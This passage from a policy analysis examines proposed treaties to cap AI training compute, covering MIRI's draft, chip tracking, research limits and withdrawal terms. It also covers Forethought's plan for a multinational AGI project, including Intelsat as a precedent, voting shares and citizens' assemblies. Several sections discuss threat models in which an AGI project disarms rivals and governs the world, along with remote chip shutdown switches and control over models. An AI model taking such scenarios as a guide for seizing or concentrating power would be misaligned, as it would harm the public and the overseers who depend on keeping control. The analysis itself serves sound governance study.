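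*The Politics of Inevitability* (The Global, 2026) adds that a claim about where the technology is heading can settle political questions without open debate. If the leaders' advantage is permanent, a small state can only choose a patron, but if cheaper models keep catching up, it has room to build something with its neighbours. A treaty that assumes a permanent advantage could make it permanent, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty fixed its list of nuclear-weapon states. Brazil or Indonesia might reasonably sign a cap that binds everyone equally and refuse one that lets only Washington and Beijing decide when it ends.

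## Treaties that would cap AI training, 2025 and 2026

The AI treaties drafted so far differ on whether countries like Brazil and Indonesia should have a vote, but they would require members to give up mostly the same things. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on training above a fixed amount of compute, and borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In 2025 the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* published a fuller text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, whose writers warn that they are not well versed in international law. The MIRI draft followed in November 2025 and reuses much of that text's wording. When Scher and colleagues published the MIRI draft in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still conceded that the political will for it did not exist.

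### The cap and the approval rule

The MIRI draft would require governments to forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval in advance, and smaller runs would need none. Models that already exist when the treaty starts would have a lower limit of 10²³ for further training, because developers have released many of them publicly and nobody can recall them. The cap would forbid runs of a size that dozens of developers had already completed. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, including China's DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴.

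A parliament that joined could no longer legally allow training runs above the cap, but it could still set a stricter limit. The cap therefore restricts voters who want faster AI development, while those who want slower development keep all their options and gain some assurance that other countries will hold back too. Whether Rodrik's conflict appears would depend on which way public opinion moved after ratification.

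The approval rule is the harder one for most governments to accept. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be on site and sign off before a mid-sized training run began, and either could refuse or demand changes. The article lists withholding data from officials as one ground for refusal, but it does not limit inspectors to that ground and sets no deadline. A government that objected could use the treaty's general dispute procedure, which the same two countries control.

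Suppose a Brazilian hospital network wanted to train a diagnostic model with 10²³ operations. It would have to hand over its training code, let officials examine its patient data under supervision, and use only techniques on an approved list. The Director-General could exempt medical models as a class, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption. Brazil's parliament would have agreed to this procedure when it ratified the treaty, but would have no part in decisions made under it.

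The draft also defines any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A company that exceeded the limits because it miscounted its operations would legally be attempting to build superintelligence, which the draft allows other members to stop by force.

### What twelve days of computing costs

The draft measures computing capacity in units of one H100, an Nvidia chip that can do nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Assume that each chip runs steadily at 10¹⁵. A run of *F* operations on *N* chips then takes

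*t* = *F* / (*N* × 10¹⁵) seconds

The treaty would ban a training run of 10²⁴ operations, which takes about 12 days on 1,000 H100 chips. At 2025 prices those chips cost roughly $30 million, which a mid-sized company could afford. A run of 10²² operations, which would need American and Chinese signatures, takes about 12 days on ten H100s. Those cost about $300,000, which a university department could afford.

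Scher and colleagues chose their limit on chip ownership with these numbers in mind. Anyone with more than 16 H100s' worth of chips in one place or one network would have to keep them in a declared building open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s can reach 10²², where the approval rule starts, in about a week, but need about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts. The owner of a small cluster could therefore skip the approval rule without anyone noticing, but could not realistically break the ban.

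Princeton University announced a cluster of 300 H100s in 2024. At the assumed speed, it would reach 10²² operations in about nine hours and 10²⁴ in 39 days, so it would fall under the treaty. Many banks, hospitals and other universities probably own more than 16 such chips too. The draft requires continuous checks on these chips wherever they are, which for now means cameras and people on site. Owners of small clusters could instead move their chips to a large monitored data centre and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do. That would be a modest burden for a bank but a larger one for a defence ministry. The draft allows lighter physical access at sensitive sites, and Scher and colleagues admit that other members may see this as unfair.

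### Tracking the chips

Inspectors need to know where the chips are and whether anyone is using them to train a model or only to run one. Governments would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to find and register every cluster above the limit, and would then update the register every 90 days. The treaty's technical body would have to approve each transfer of AI chips, even within one country, but private companies could keep their chips.

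Better technology could eventually replace some inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of controlling chips and found that a treaty would most need the least developed ones, such as a tamper-resistant counter inside the chip that records how much the chip computes. According to estimates Ansari cites, these would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Existing rules in the European Union and the United States have relied on figures that companies report about themselves.

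Technology that replaces on-site inspections may not protect sovereignty, however. The MIRI draft allows chips that the Executive Council could switch off remotely if it could not verify how their owner was using them. A country whose ministries and hospitals depended on such chips would keep its legal powers, but two foreign governments acting together could shut down the computers it needs to govern. That would be a much larger loss of effective sovereignty than a visit from an inspector.

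Controls on chip production would burden Taiwan most. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Executive Council could limit how many AI chips the world produces each year. Sales of chip-making machines, even between members, would need the council's unanimous approval. Taiwan could not easily sign, because China claims it as its own territory, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound, as it has done with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan's legislature could vote on that declaration, but a council on which Beijing had a veto would then set limits on the island's most important industry.

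### Limits on research

A cap on compute would gradually stop working if nothing else changed. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability to a third every year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is about 100. Ten chips could then do in 12 days the training that now takes a thousand chips 12 days.

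The limit on owning chips would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 chips to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years it would be less than a single H100, and inspectors would be looking for individual computers.

The draft tries to avoid this by restricting research that makes training cheaper. Article VIII covers better ways to train general-purpose models, more efficient AI chips, and methods of training across many scattered clusters. The last restriction matters because 63 laboratories with 16 chips each could pool about a thousand. Governments would have to stop people from doing, funding, publishing or teaching prohibited work.

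Restrictions on AI research would be much harder to verify than limits on chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that around half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were produced with fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every cluster that small, so inspectors would have to watch people instead. Scher lists 28 possible tools, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI systems that review a company's code, monitoring software on researchers' work devices, polygraphs and sting operations. Scher says some of these may prove undesirable, and leaves open exactly what research a treaty should forbid.

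Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so most voters would never meet an inspector. The intrusion on people with those skills would be severe. For example, American and Chinese officials could interview a South Korean professor about past work, perhaps with a Korean official present. Scher thinks penalties could plausibly include prison, and guesses that research effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level.

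Research limits affect democracy more directly than a compute cap does, because they restrict speech. In the United States, they might be unlawful even under a ratified treaty. Four Supreme Court justices reasoned in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that no treaty can free the government from the Constitution's limits, and later courts have followed them. Since 1946, American law has treated nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment someone thinks of them, but nobody knows whether that rule would survive a full challenge. In 1979 the government stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after others published similar material, so the Supreme Court never decided the question.

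The limits would also make it harder to judge the treaty. To decide whether a cap of 10²⁴ was still necessary, voters would need to know how quickly training methods were improving, which researchers could no longer discuss freely. The treaty's technical body would test models trained under the cap, but its Director-General would decide whether to publish the results, and could do so only if publication might reduce the risk of extinction. Requiring the body to publish a yearly summary of those tests would give voters more information, and the summary need not reveal how anyone trained the models.

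Scher and colleagues answer the charge of authoritarianism by comparing their treaty with what they expect without it. They think a private company is likely to build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could leave one to ten people in control of it. A cap can be lifted later, but people may be unable to take back power from a superintelligent system or its owners. This is a good argument if superintelligence is close and as powerful as they believe. It is a weaker defence of any particular method, since a government could misuse a register of researchers even if the fears behind it were correct.

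### Finding hidden computers

The research limits might not work, so it matters how well inspectors could cope if training needed fewer chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, divide the inspectors' job into watching known facilities, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, but the other two tasks to remain possible even if dangerous models needed far fewer chips, because inspectors can watch each known chip and only a few factories make new ones.

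Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At the assumed speed, 10,000 chips would reach the cap of 10²⁴ in 28 hours. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need 12 days and a tenth of the power. Satellites might well miss it, so investigators would have to rely on sales records, building permits and informants. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The remaining 4.5 million chips would fill 4,500 such clusters, though many of the chips surely belong to ordinary firms that nobody has tried to trace.

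If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need only one big search, at the start of the treaty. This would limit the intrusion, and it favours signing early, while dangerous training still needs a large building. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only whether a search was technically possible and set aside its effects on sovereignty. The two are connected, because inspectors looking for smaller clusters would have to enter more ordinary buildings. Eventually they would need powers to search private premises, and in most democracies courts would want to approve each search.

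Frontier models need less compute than many outsiders assumed. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, an ability that now needs 10²⁶ operations will reach the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years. If it actually needs 3 × 10²⁵, it will get there in only 3.1 years. Each threefold overestimate of today's compute therefore means one year less warning than expected.

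On LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since some plans assumed that unmonitored computers would stay harmless for a while. Another user pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Most frontier models would still have easily exceeded MIRI's cap of 10²⁴, so the disclosure does not make the cap useless. It does suggest that inspections would have to spread sooner than expected unless the research limits worked.

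#### Thresholds that governments already use

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to determine which developers must follow its safety rules. Anthropic supported the law in 2025 but has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The article quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the 10²⁶ threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. The EU already uses 10²⁵, and Ansari cites experts who recommended raising it to 10²⁶.

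Experts can thus disagree about whether to raise or lower a threshold. A legislature can settle the question in domestic law and revise the law later, but under the MIRI draft, two governments would have to settle it for everyone.

A treaty could also limit something other than compute. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Kaplan shared Anthropic's figures but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so developers held to a loss limit would have a reason to put more effort into that stage. An inspector would also need access to the model to measure its loss, whereas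 compute can be estimated from the number of chips and how long they run.

### States that never signed

The MIRI treaty would also affect countries that did not join. Members could not sell them AI chips or chip-making machines without permission, which would be refused by default under the draft. According to MIRI's summary, members need not act against outsiders but must not impede reasonable measures by members that do. If a member had credible evidence that an outsider was trying to build superintelligence, it could sabotage the outsider's computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

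The attacking country would judge the evidence itself and would have to publish its reasons. The Executive Council would review the attack, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against its own strike.

A treaty cannot create duties for a state that has not accepted it, and its members cannot waive an outsider's right under the UN Charter not to be attacked. Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence. Many governments accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack, but far fewer would accept a strike on a data centre that might one day produce a dangerous system.

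This clause takes formal sovereignty from countries whose parliaments never ratified the treaty, and the treaty gives their voters no remedy. Their government could join and be allowed to own large clusters under supervision, but like Rhode Island in 1790, it would be choosing under threat of losing its trade. The counterargument is that people elsewhere would have had no vote on a data centre that might kill them. Exempting outsiders would defeat the treaty's purpose if Scher and colleagues are right about the danger, but if they are wrong, the clause gives powerful countries a legal pretext to bomb weaker ones.

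### Who could change the rules

The draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have members set up an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference, an executive council and a technical secretariat. Its training limits match MIRI's, and its Article IV differs mainly in who applies them.

| | MIRI draft | Agency draft |
|---|---|---|
| Body in which every member votes | None | A conference, at least once a year |
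| Executive council | The United States and China at first | Five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states |
| Keeping an emergency change beyond 30 days | Both council members must agree | A majority of council members voting |
| Approving a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both sign | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval unless it asks for more time |
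| Ordering a challenge inspection | Both council members must agree | A majority of the council |
| Paying for the technical staff | The council members | All members, on a scale based on UN dues |

The Brazilian hospital would be better off under the agency. Brazil's regulators would deal with international staff, could appeal against long delays, and could campaign for one of the elected council seats. Under Article VII of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft, the agency itself would check how members used their chips. It could share details of a declared training run only if it found a violation, whereas MIRI's technical body would pass everything it learned to Washington and Beijing.

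Great powers would give up much more control under the agency draft than under the MIRI draft. A majority of the agency's council could send inspectors to an American site over American objections, while under the MIRI draft neither the United States nor China would face a challenge inspection it opposed. A quorum of the agency's council is ten of its fifteen members, so six votes could be enough to keep a new cap in place. It is hard to imagine two-thirds of the US Senate accepting these terms. Scher and colleagues defend the MIRI draft's smaller council by saying that fewer parties make an agreement easier to adapt.

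The agency's voting rules would not be very democratic either. Each state would have one vote in the conference, so Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would count for as much as India's 1.4 billion. Officials would cast the votes, and there would be no elected assembly like the European Parliament. Still, voters who disliked their government's AI policy could elect a government that voted differently in the conference, whereas under the MIRI draft an election in India would change nothing in the council.

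#### Ratification and review

National parliaments would presumably have to ratify either treaty, which gives the original cap a reasonable democratic basis but does much less for later changes. In the MIRI draft, an amendment takes effect for every member as soon as the two council members agree on it, so Kenya or Canada could be bound by a text its parliament had never seen. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the EU's treaties, by contrast, let any one member block an amendment.

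A legislature could attach conditions to its consent, for example that its government's representative vote against any amendment the legislature has not approved. Germany's constitutional court has pushed German governments towards something like this in EU affairs. Under the MIRI draft, however, this condition would help only the two countries with a representative on the council.

Every three years, the council in MIRI's proposed treaty would invite all members to a review conference, which could assess how the treaty was working but not change it. This would give governments without a council seat a regular chance to complain in public. The NPT's review conferences show that such a chance may be useful, but also that governments can easily let a conference fail when they have nothing to fear from its failure.

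Neither draft forbids the Director-General from reissuing the same thirty-day emergency change on the thirty-first day. Drafters should add a sentence to prevent this, because the emergency power covers the training cap, the size of clusters that inspectors may monitor, and the boundary of forbidden research.

MIRI's staged plan would give voters better chances to intervene. The United States and China would start with joint declarations, then tell each other about large training runs, then negotiate the full ban while testing ways to verify it, and then put it into force. Legislatures could stop the process at any stage before the treaty took effect without having to dismantle anything. Scher and colleagues call this one possible path and do not recommend it over others. It would also take time that they believe the world may not have.

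### How such a treaty would end

Under the MIRI draft, withdrawing from the treaty would not restore the choice voters had given up, though the right to withdraw ought to be their final safeguard. A government that left would regain the legal power to permit any training, but it would already have lost its large clusters, and members would refuse to sell it new ones. Voters who had elected that government because they wanted more AI would end up with less than they had inside the treaty, since members can still run existing models. *Article XV* of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft has the same terms.

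In practice, the United States or China might keep its chips and dare the other to act, which a smaller state could not do. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties, and they mention harsher possibilities, such as switches that would let each of the two powers permanently disable the other's chips. These would bind the great powers more equally, but they would also make it practically impossible for voters in either country to take it out of the treaty.

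Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the treaty's limits when they are no longer needed, for example after years of success in making AI systems safe, or once experts agree that the safety methods work. But they do not write these conditions into the treaty. The limits would stay until the council agreed to lift them, even if nearly every other member thought the danger had passed.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares eight existing treaties or pairs of treaties, including the NPT, the Paris climate agreement and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. None set out criteria for ending the whole agreement once its aim was met. Their exit terms mostly covered a state that wanted to leave early. This may be harmless in a ban on biological weapons, because nobody expects to want those weapons back. But limits on AI also hold back medical and economic benefits,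 so members need some idea of when the limits will end.

Finke's first requirement for a condition that would relax the limits was accuracy: it should be met only when the danger had really fallen. The second was preserving sovereignty, which ranked above being easy to verify and having worked in earlier treaties. Sovereignty ranked so high because governments are likely to change their views about AI faster than about most subjects, and a government that sees no legal way out of a treaty is more likely to cheat.

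A fixed end date is the easiest condition to verify, but companies could spend the final years preparing for a race and lobbying against renewal. An expert council might judge the danger better, but member states might disagree with it about which risks matter or how much risk is worth taking. Dahl made the same objection to relying on nuclear strategists.

Finke therefore recommends keeping the limits for a fixed period, while a new organisation, set up at the start, works out the conditions for relaxing them afterwards. This gives experts time to learn what safe development requires before anyone commits to a test for it. It also gives the organisation unusual power. Governments normally set a central bank's goal in law and let it choose interest rates, whereas this organisation would also define the goal. Requiring national parliaments to approve its conditions would restore some control,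 though each vote would give any one country another chance to block the rest.

Members could also leave in extraordinary circumstances. Finke suggests four months' notice, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. With a longer notice period, members that wanted to respond would still be bound when the outsider began training. About 72% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites require more than four months' notice.

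A new government could also use this clause to carry out an election promise within months, if it was willing to call the change in its views extraordinary. This would put the other members at risk. If the departing country kept its chips, 100,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations within about 12 days after the notice period ended. Finke assumes that members cannot shut down one another's computers, but accepts that reliable monitoring could change the calculation. MIRI's twelve months of notice allow time to remove the chips before the withdrawal takes effect.

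The end date also determines whether supporters or opponents of the cap have to win the argument. The MIRI draft sets no end date for the cap, so either the United States or China can keep it in place by rejecting any change. Under a fixed term that needed unanimous renewal, either could end the cap by refusing to renew it. Voters who had come to doubt the cap would much prefer a fixed term, because its supporters would have to persuade them again. Scher and colleagues, who think the halt might have to last for decades, chose an unlimited duration.

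## A joint AGI project and global democratic control, 2025 and 2026

A cap would keep everyone from training the most powerful AI. Some people would prefer several governments to build it together, so that no single company or country controls it. Forethought, a research nonprofit in Oxford, worked out an unusually detailed version of this idea in 2025 and 2026. It says its 2026 papers are work in progress and that it does not plan to continue this line of research.

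The project would aim to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) defines AGI as an AI system, or a collection of them, that can do essentially all economically useful tasks that people can do, including physical work such as plumbing, more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) used a less demanding definition, under which AGI only has to match the most capable people at cognitive work. The definition would have legal consequences because the project's founding rules would expire at most five years after AGI arrives. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether it had arrived, and so when the founders had to renegotiate their powers.

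### From research project to world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might end up governing the world, even if no one planned it.

The argument assumes that developers can solve alignment, meaning they can get an AI to pursue the aims they give it. The project then has to write a constitution setting out how its AI should behave. Since no constitution covers every case and somebody has to be able to amend it, the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final word. The board would then control the AGI and the later systems the project builds.

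The argument also assumes a large intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that produces better AI and superintelligence quickly follows. Forethought thinks the project might then be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The project could hand power back, for instance by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

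How far ahead the project would get depends heavily on the speed of progress. Scher and colleagues guessed that the nearest Chinese company trails the American leaders by around six months. They assume that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, so a six-month lead would make the leader's training about 1.7 times as efficient as its rival's. Forethought suggests that an intelligence explosion might improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year, in which case the same lead would make it about 316 times as efficient. The smaller gap would be a commercial advantage, while the larger one might be enough to dominate other countries. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, and Forethought claims only that the evidence does not rule out a very fast explosion.

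Whether anyone could still step in would depend on who ran the project. A government can watch a company and seize it. Other countries can threaten a government with war, or refuse to sell it chip-making equipment, until it shares the model. Such threats would work less well against a group of allied governments that together owned the whole chip supply chain. A multilateral project is therefore more likely to become a world government than a project run by a company or a single government, and it is also the option Forethought recommends.

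Forethought's main worry is dictatorship, which helps explain its support for a joint project. If one government in a group turned authoritarian, the others could resist it. A chief executive who controlled an AGI might ignore the company's board, and company boards were not designed to govern the public. Forethought also expects that a government would take over a private project anyway, in a hurry and without involving its allies. But the recommendation depends on the assumption that somebody is likely to gain this much power. If rival developers would otherwise stay close together, a joint monopoly could create the very concentration of power it is meant to make safe. Forethought claims only that the possibility of world government makes a joint project more attractive, not that such a project is best all things considered.

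### The Intelsat precedent

Forethought takes its model from Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. In 1961 President Kennedy wanted a quick victory in the space race, and the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in this technology. It could have built the system alone but chose to share it, partly to win over developing countries and partly because the telephone company AT&T would otherwise have built a network mainly for rich ones. Even so, American officials kept the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, in part because they expected them to demand one vote per country.

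The talks took only two years. Under the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), members voted in proportion to their shares in the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with about 60% of the votes. For fourteen kinds of decision, such as budgets and the type of satellite, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percentage points. For some of these, 8.5 points were enough if members had not agreed after sixty days. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 points between them, so European governments could delay those decisions but not block them permanently. A member could leave on three months' notice after settling its debts.

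Other governments accepted American control because it was temporary. The interim agreement called for permanent terms by January 1970. These came three years late and capped the American share at 40%. The permanent agreement (INTELSAT, 1971) gave each state one vote in an Assembly of Parties, which decided matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. The Assembly could amend the treaty but otherwise mostly gave opinions and recommendations, while a board with votes weighted by use ran the satellites. The network reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and its members privatised it in 2001.

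Intelsat is good evidence that the United States will sometimes share a strategic technology it could have kept, but weaker evidence that a country will give up control of AGI on schedule. Everyone involved in 1964 expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans could wait for a stronger bargaining position. Forethought concedes that if American dominance grew over time, the United States might be less willing to make this trade. And in the scenario that worries Forethought most, whoever controls the first AGI quickly gains enormous power.

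The rule for a missed deadline therefore matters. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them, so the country they favoured lost nothing by waiting. Forethought's draft treaty requires permanent terms within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner, but has no rule for what happens if talks fail. Drafters could reduce the largest member's share of votes every year after the deadline, which would give that member a reason to settle.

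### Who would control the votes

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to chip production. Taiwan is at least as important, but Forethought would leave it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later as an ordinary member.

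Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the cap in the MIRI draft. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would speed up AI development. Forethought accepts that in return for a lead large enough to let the project pause for a few months at dangerous moments.

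The United States would hold 52% of the votes, in line with its share of the investment, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% of the shares would go to countries that neither attacked members nor trained large models without permission. The remaining 23% would be for sale to later members, including companies, but companies would have no vote.

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the American government would decide those alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders. Such decisions would include which company builds AGI, what its constitution must rule out, when to release a model and how to amend the treaty.

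The two-thirds rule may not restrain the United States much by itself. If companies bought the whole 23% and only shares that carry votes counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, or 67.5%, which is just over two-thirds. The real protection would be the requirement for six founders to agree, which is in Forethought's outline of the plan but missing from the voting rule in its draft treaty. The omission is probably a slip, and Forethought expects many of its details to be wrong. But without the requirement, the American government might not need anyone's consent to change the AI's constitution.

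The plan would also put half of the project's data centres in the United States and half in other founding countries, and give the leaders of every founding country access to switches that shut them down. The project would encrypt the model and split it among the founders, so that six of them would have to agree before anyone could use it. If these measures worked, they could stop an American president from seizing the model. But computers generally need a decrypted copy of a model to run it, so soldiers who took over a working data centre might be able to copy the model.

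The draft treaty does not specify how a member would leave. New Zealand could presumably stop paying, but it would have nowhere else to get AGI. The United States would still have half of the data centres on its own soil.

An election's effect on the project would therefore depend heavily on which member held it. A new American government could change most of the project's policies in its first week, while a new Japanese government would control a few per cent of the votes, although it could join others in blocking a major decision. The plan pools sovereignty among the founders to some extent, but the United States can never be outvoted on ordinary questions.

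### Why not give everyone a vote?

Forethought's strongest reason for a coalition is that global democracy would require the United States to give up a lot of power, and pressing for it might lead Washington to build AGI alone. A coalition that constrains the United States a little would be better for everybody than one that never forms. But what is feasible depends partly on what other countries are prepared to do. Forethought lists threats that the allies could make, such as withholding chip-making machines, closing their markets or forbidding their citizens to work on American projects. The allies could use the same threats to win votes for poorer countries, though they would have little reason to do so.

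Forethought also compares the number of people whom each arrangement would represent. Going from *N*₁ people to *N*₂ people gains

log₁₀(*N*₂ / *N*₁)

orders of magnitude. Going from one dictator to a hundred million voters gains eight, and going from hundreds of millions to the whole world gains only about one more. The figures hold up fairly well. The nine founding countries have about 760 million people, which is 8.9 orders of magnitude above one person, and the world's 8.2 billion people are another 1.0 above that.

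The problem is the scale. Replacing a dictator with a junta of ten also gains one order of magnitude, so it would count for as much as giving a vote to the other 7.4 billion people. Forethought chose this scale out of interest in moral diversity, the range of values that have some influence over the future, which probably does grow more slowly than the number of people. But a headcount measures diversity poorly. A thousand people drawn at random from the whole world would score only 3, yet they would probably give far more weight to Hindu, Muslim and African views than the 760 million do.

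The scale also doesn't measure protection. People who have a vote can punish a government that harms them, and the plan would deny that power to nine people in ten. Forethought adds that most beings who matter morally are future people, animals and perhaps digital minds, and that neither arrangement would represent them. That is true, but the same argument would justify leaving out anyone, including half of Americans.

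The last reason rests on a survey of 24 countries, in which 64% of people approved of having a strong leader or the army in charge at home, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. Forethought infers that global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian.

Surveys like this deserve some caution. A combined figure depends heavily on whether India counts as one country among 24 or by its population, and someone who likes the idea of a strong leader at home may not want a foreign one to run the world. More importantly, ministers would govern the project, so their voters' opinions matter only indirectly. A single election in the United States could have more effect than the difference between 64% and 31%. The draft treaty also has no procedure for a founder that stops holding free elections, so such a founder would keep its votes. Requiring at least a three-quarters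 majority to give power to one person would address the risk more directly than excluding most of the world.

#### The people outside

Forethought admits that the project's founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control over AGI. Countries in good standing would be able to use some of the project's models cheaply, trade in AI products, and receive a share of the profits. The project would also promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty.

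Each person's share of the profits would be modest. Half of the 10% set aside would be split equally among countries and the other half in proportion to population. If every country outside the founding group qualified, India would receive about 1% of the shares, against 52% for the United States, which has less than a quarter as many people. Per person, the United States would hold about 220 times as much as India. The comparison is a little unfair, since the United States would pay for its shares, while India would get its shares free and could buy more.

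The promise about sovereignty is harder to rely on. Other countries could retaliate if the project broke its promise while it was roughly as powerful as they were, but not if it became powerful enough to govern the world, which is when they would most need the promise. The nuclear-weapon states' promise to disarm similarly became harder to enforce once the Non-Proliferation Treaty was permanent.

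The founders would also decide which countries were in good standing. If Brazilians elected a government that wanted to train its own large model, Brazil would lose its AI trade through a vote it might have no part in, under a treaty its parliament had never ratified. Forethought recognizes that outsiders might steal the model, cut corners to catch up or attack the project, and it offers them benefits mainly to discourage this. But it is reluctant to give formal power to authoritarian governments, and its plan offers little more to democracies such as India and Brazil unless they buy in.

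#### Votes that drift from population

Forethought wants each country's share of votes to be weighted and then fixed. It rejects one vote per country because around a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. It rejects one vote per person because AGI could allow rapid population growth, through digital minds with citizenship or artificial wombs. A country could then take over the project by adding people.

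Suppose the project has two members. A has 300 million people and 60 votes, and B has 200 million people and 40 votes, so each vote represents five million people. A's population stays the same and B's grows by 2% a year. After fifty years B has 538 million people, 64% of the total, but still only 40% of the votes. Each person in A then has 2.7 times as much voting power as each person in B.

If B starts creating digital citizens and its population doubles every year for ten years, it would have about 205 billion citizens. Allocating votes by population would then give it 99.9% of them. Fixed votes prevent this, but they lead to the gradual unfairness in the first case.

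The members could avoid most of both problems by recalculating votes every ten years but letting no country's share rise by more than a tenth each time. In the first case, B's share could then grow from 40% to 64% over fifty years, in step with its population. In the second, it would reach only 44% after ten years.

Forethought acknowledges the tension between fixing votes and keeping them fair. Over the five years that its interim terms might last after AGI, ordinary growth would cause only a slight drift between the two. The drift would matter if the members failed to agree on new terms or copied the old voting shares into them. Votes would also be uneven from the start, with each American having more than four times the voting power of the average person in the other founding countries.

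### Citizens chosen by lot

Some political theorists have answered doubts like Dahl's about international democracy by looking for ways to involve citizens directly. Landemore (2023), a political scientist at Yale, joined Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang in arguing for governing AI through people picked at random. Random selection avoids a global election campaign, and the people chosen have time to learn about the subject.

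An assembly of 1,000 people drawn in proportion to population would have about 177 Indians, 41 Americans and, on average, less than one New Zealander. If everyone invited came, the share of members answering yes to a yes-or-no question would usually be within about three percentage points of the share worldwide. But people with small children, no passport or a fear of their own government would often refuse.

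In August 2026, Landemore proposed a fuller plan with three stages in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. Thousands of people would then discuss the results online with the help of AI facilitators. Finally, countries would hold assemblies, and where possible referendums, and send the results to a global citizens' assembly convened by the UN, which could approve, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

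Parts of this have worked on a smaller scale. In 2022 Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries online to discuss harassment in virtual reality. In 2023 Anthropic drew up principles for a model from the views of about 1,000 Americans, and the resulting model was less biased in some areas than one trained on principles written by Anthropic's staff. These exercises show that ordinary people can discuss such subjects usefully. But the companies chose the questions and could ignore the answers, so the exercises don't show whether a company or government would obey an assembly against its own interests.

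The first stage would also leave a large gap in mainland China, because Landemore would rely on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, whose chatbots are not officially available there. The models that summarise people's answers could also distort them. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualist than any society surveyed. Landemore accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, but points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and later generations corrected them. That correction took more than a century in many countries. If Forethought is right about the speed of an intelligence explosion, there may be much less time to correct a constitution for AI.

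#### Could an assembly help to slow the race?

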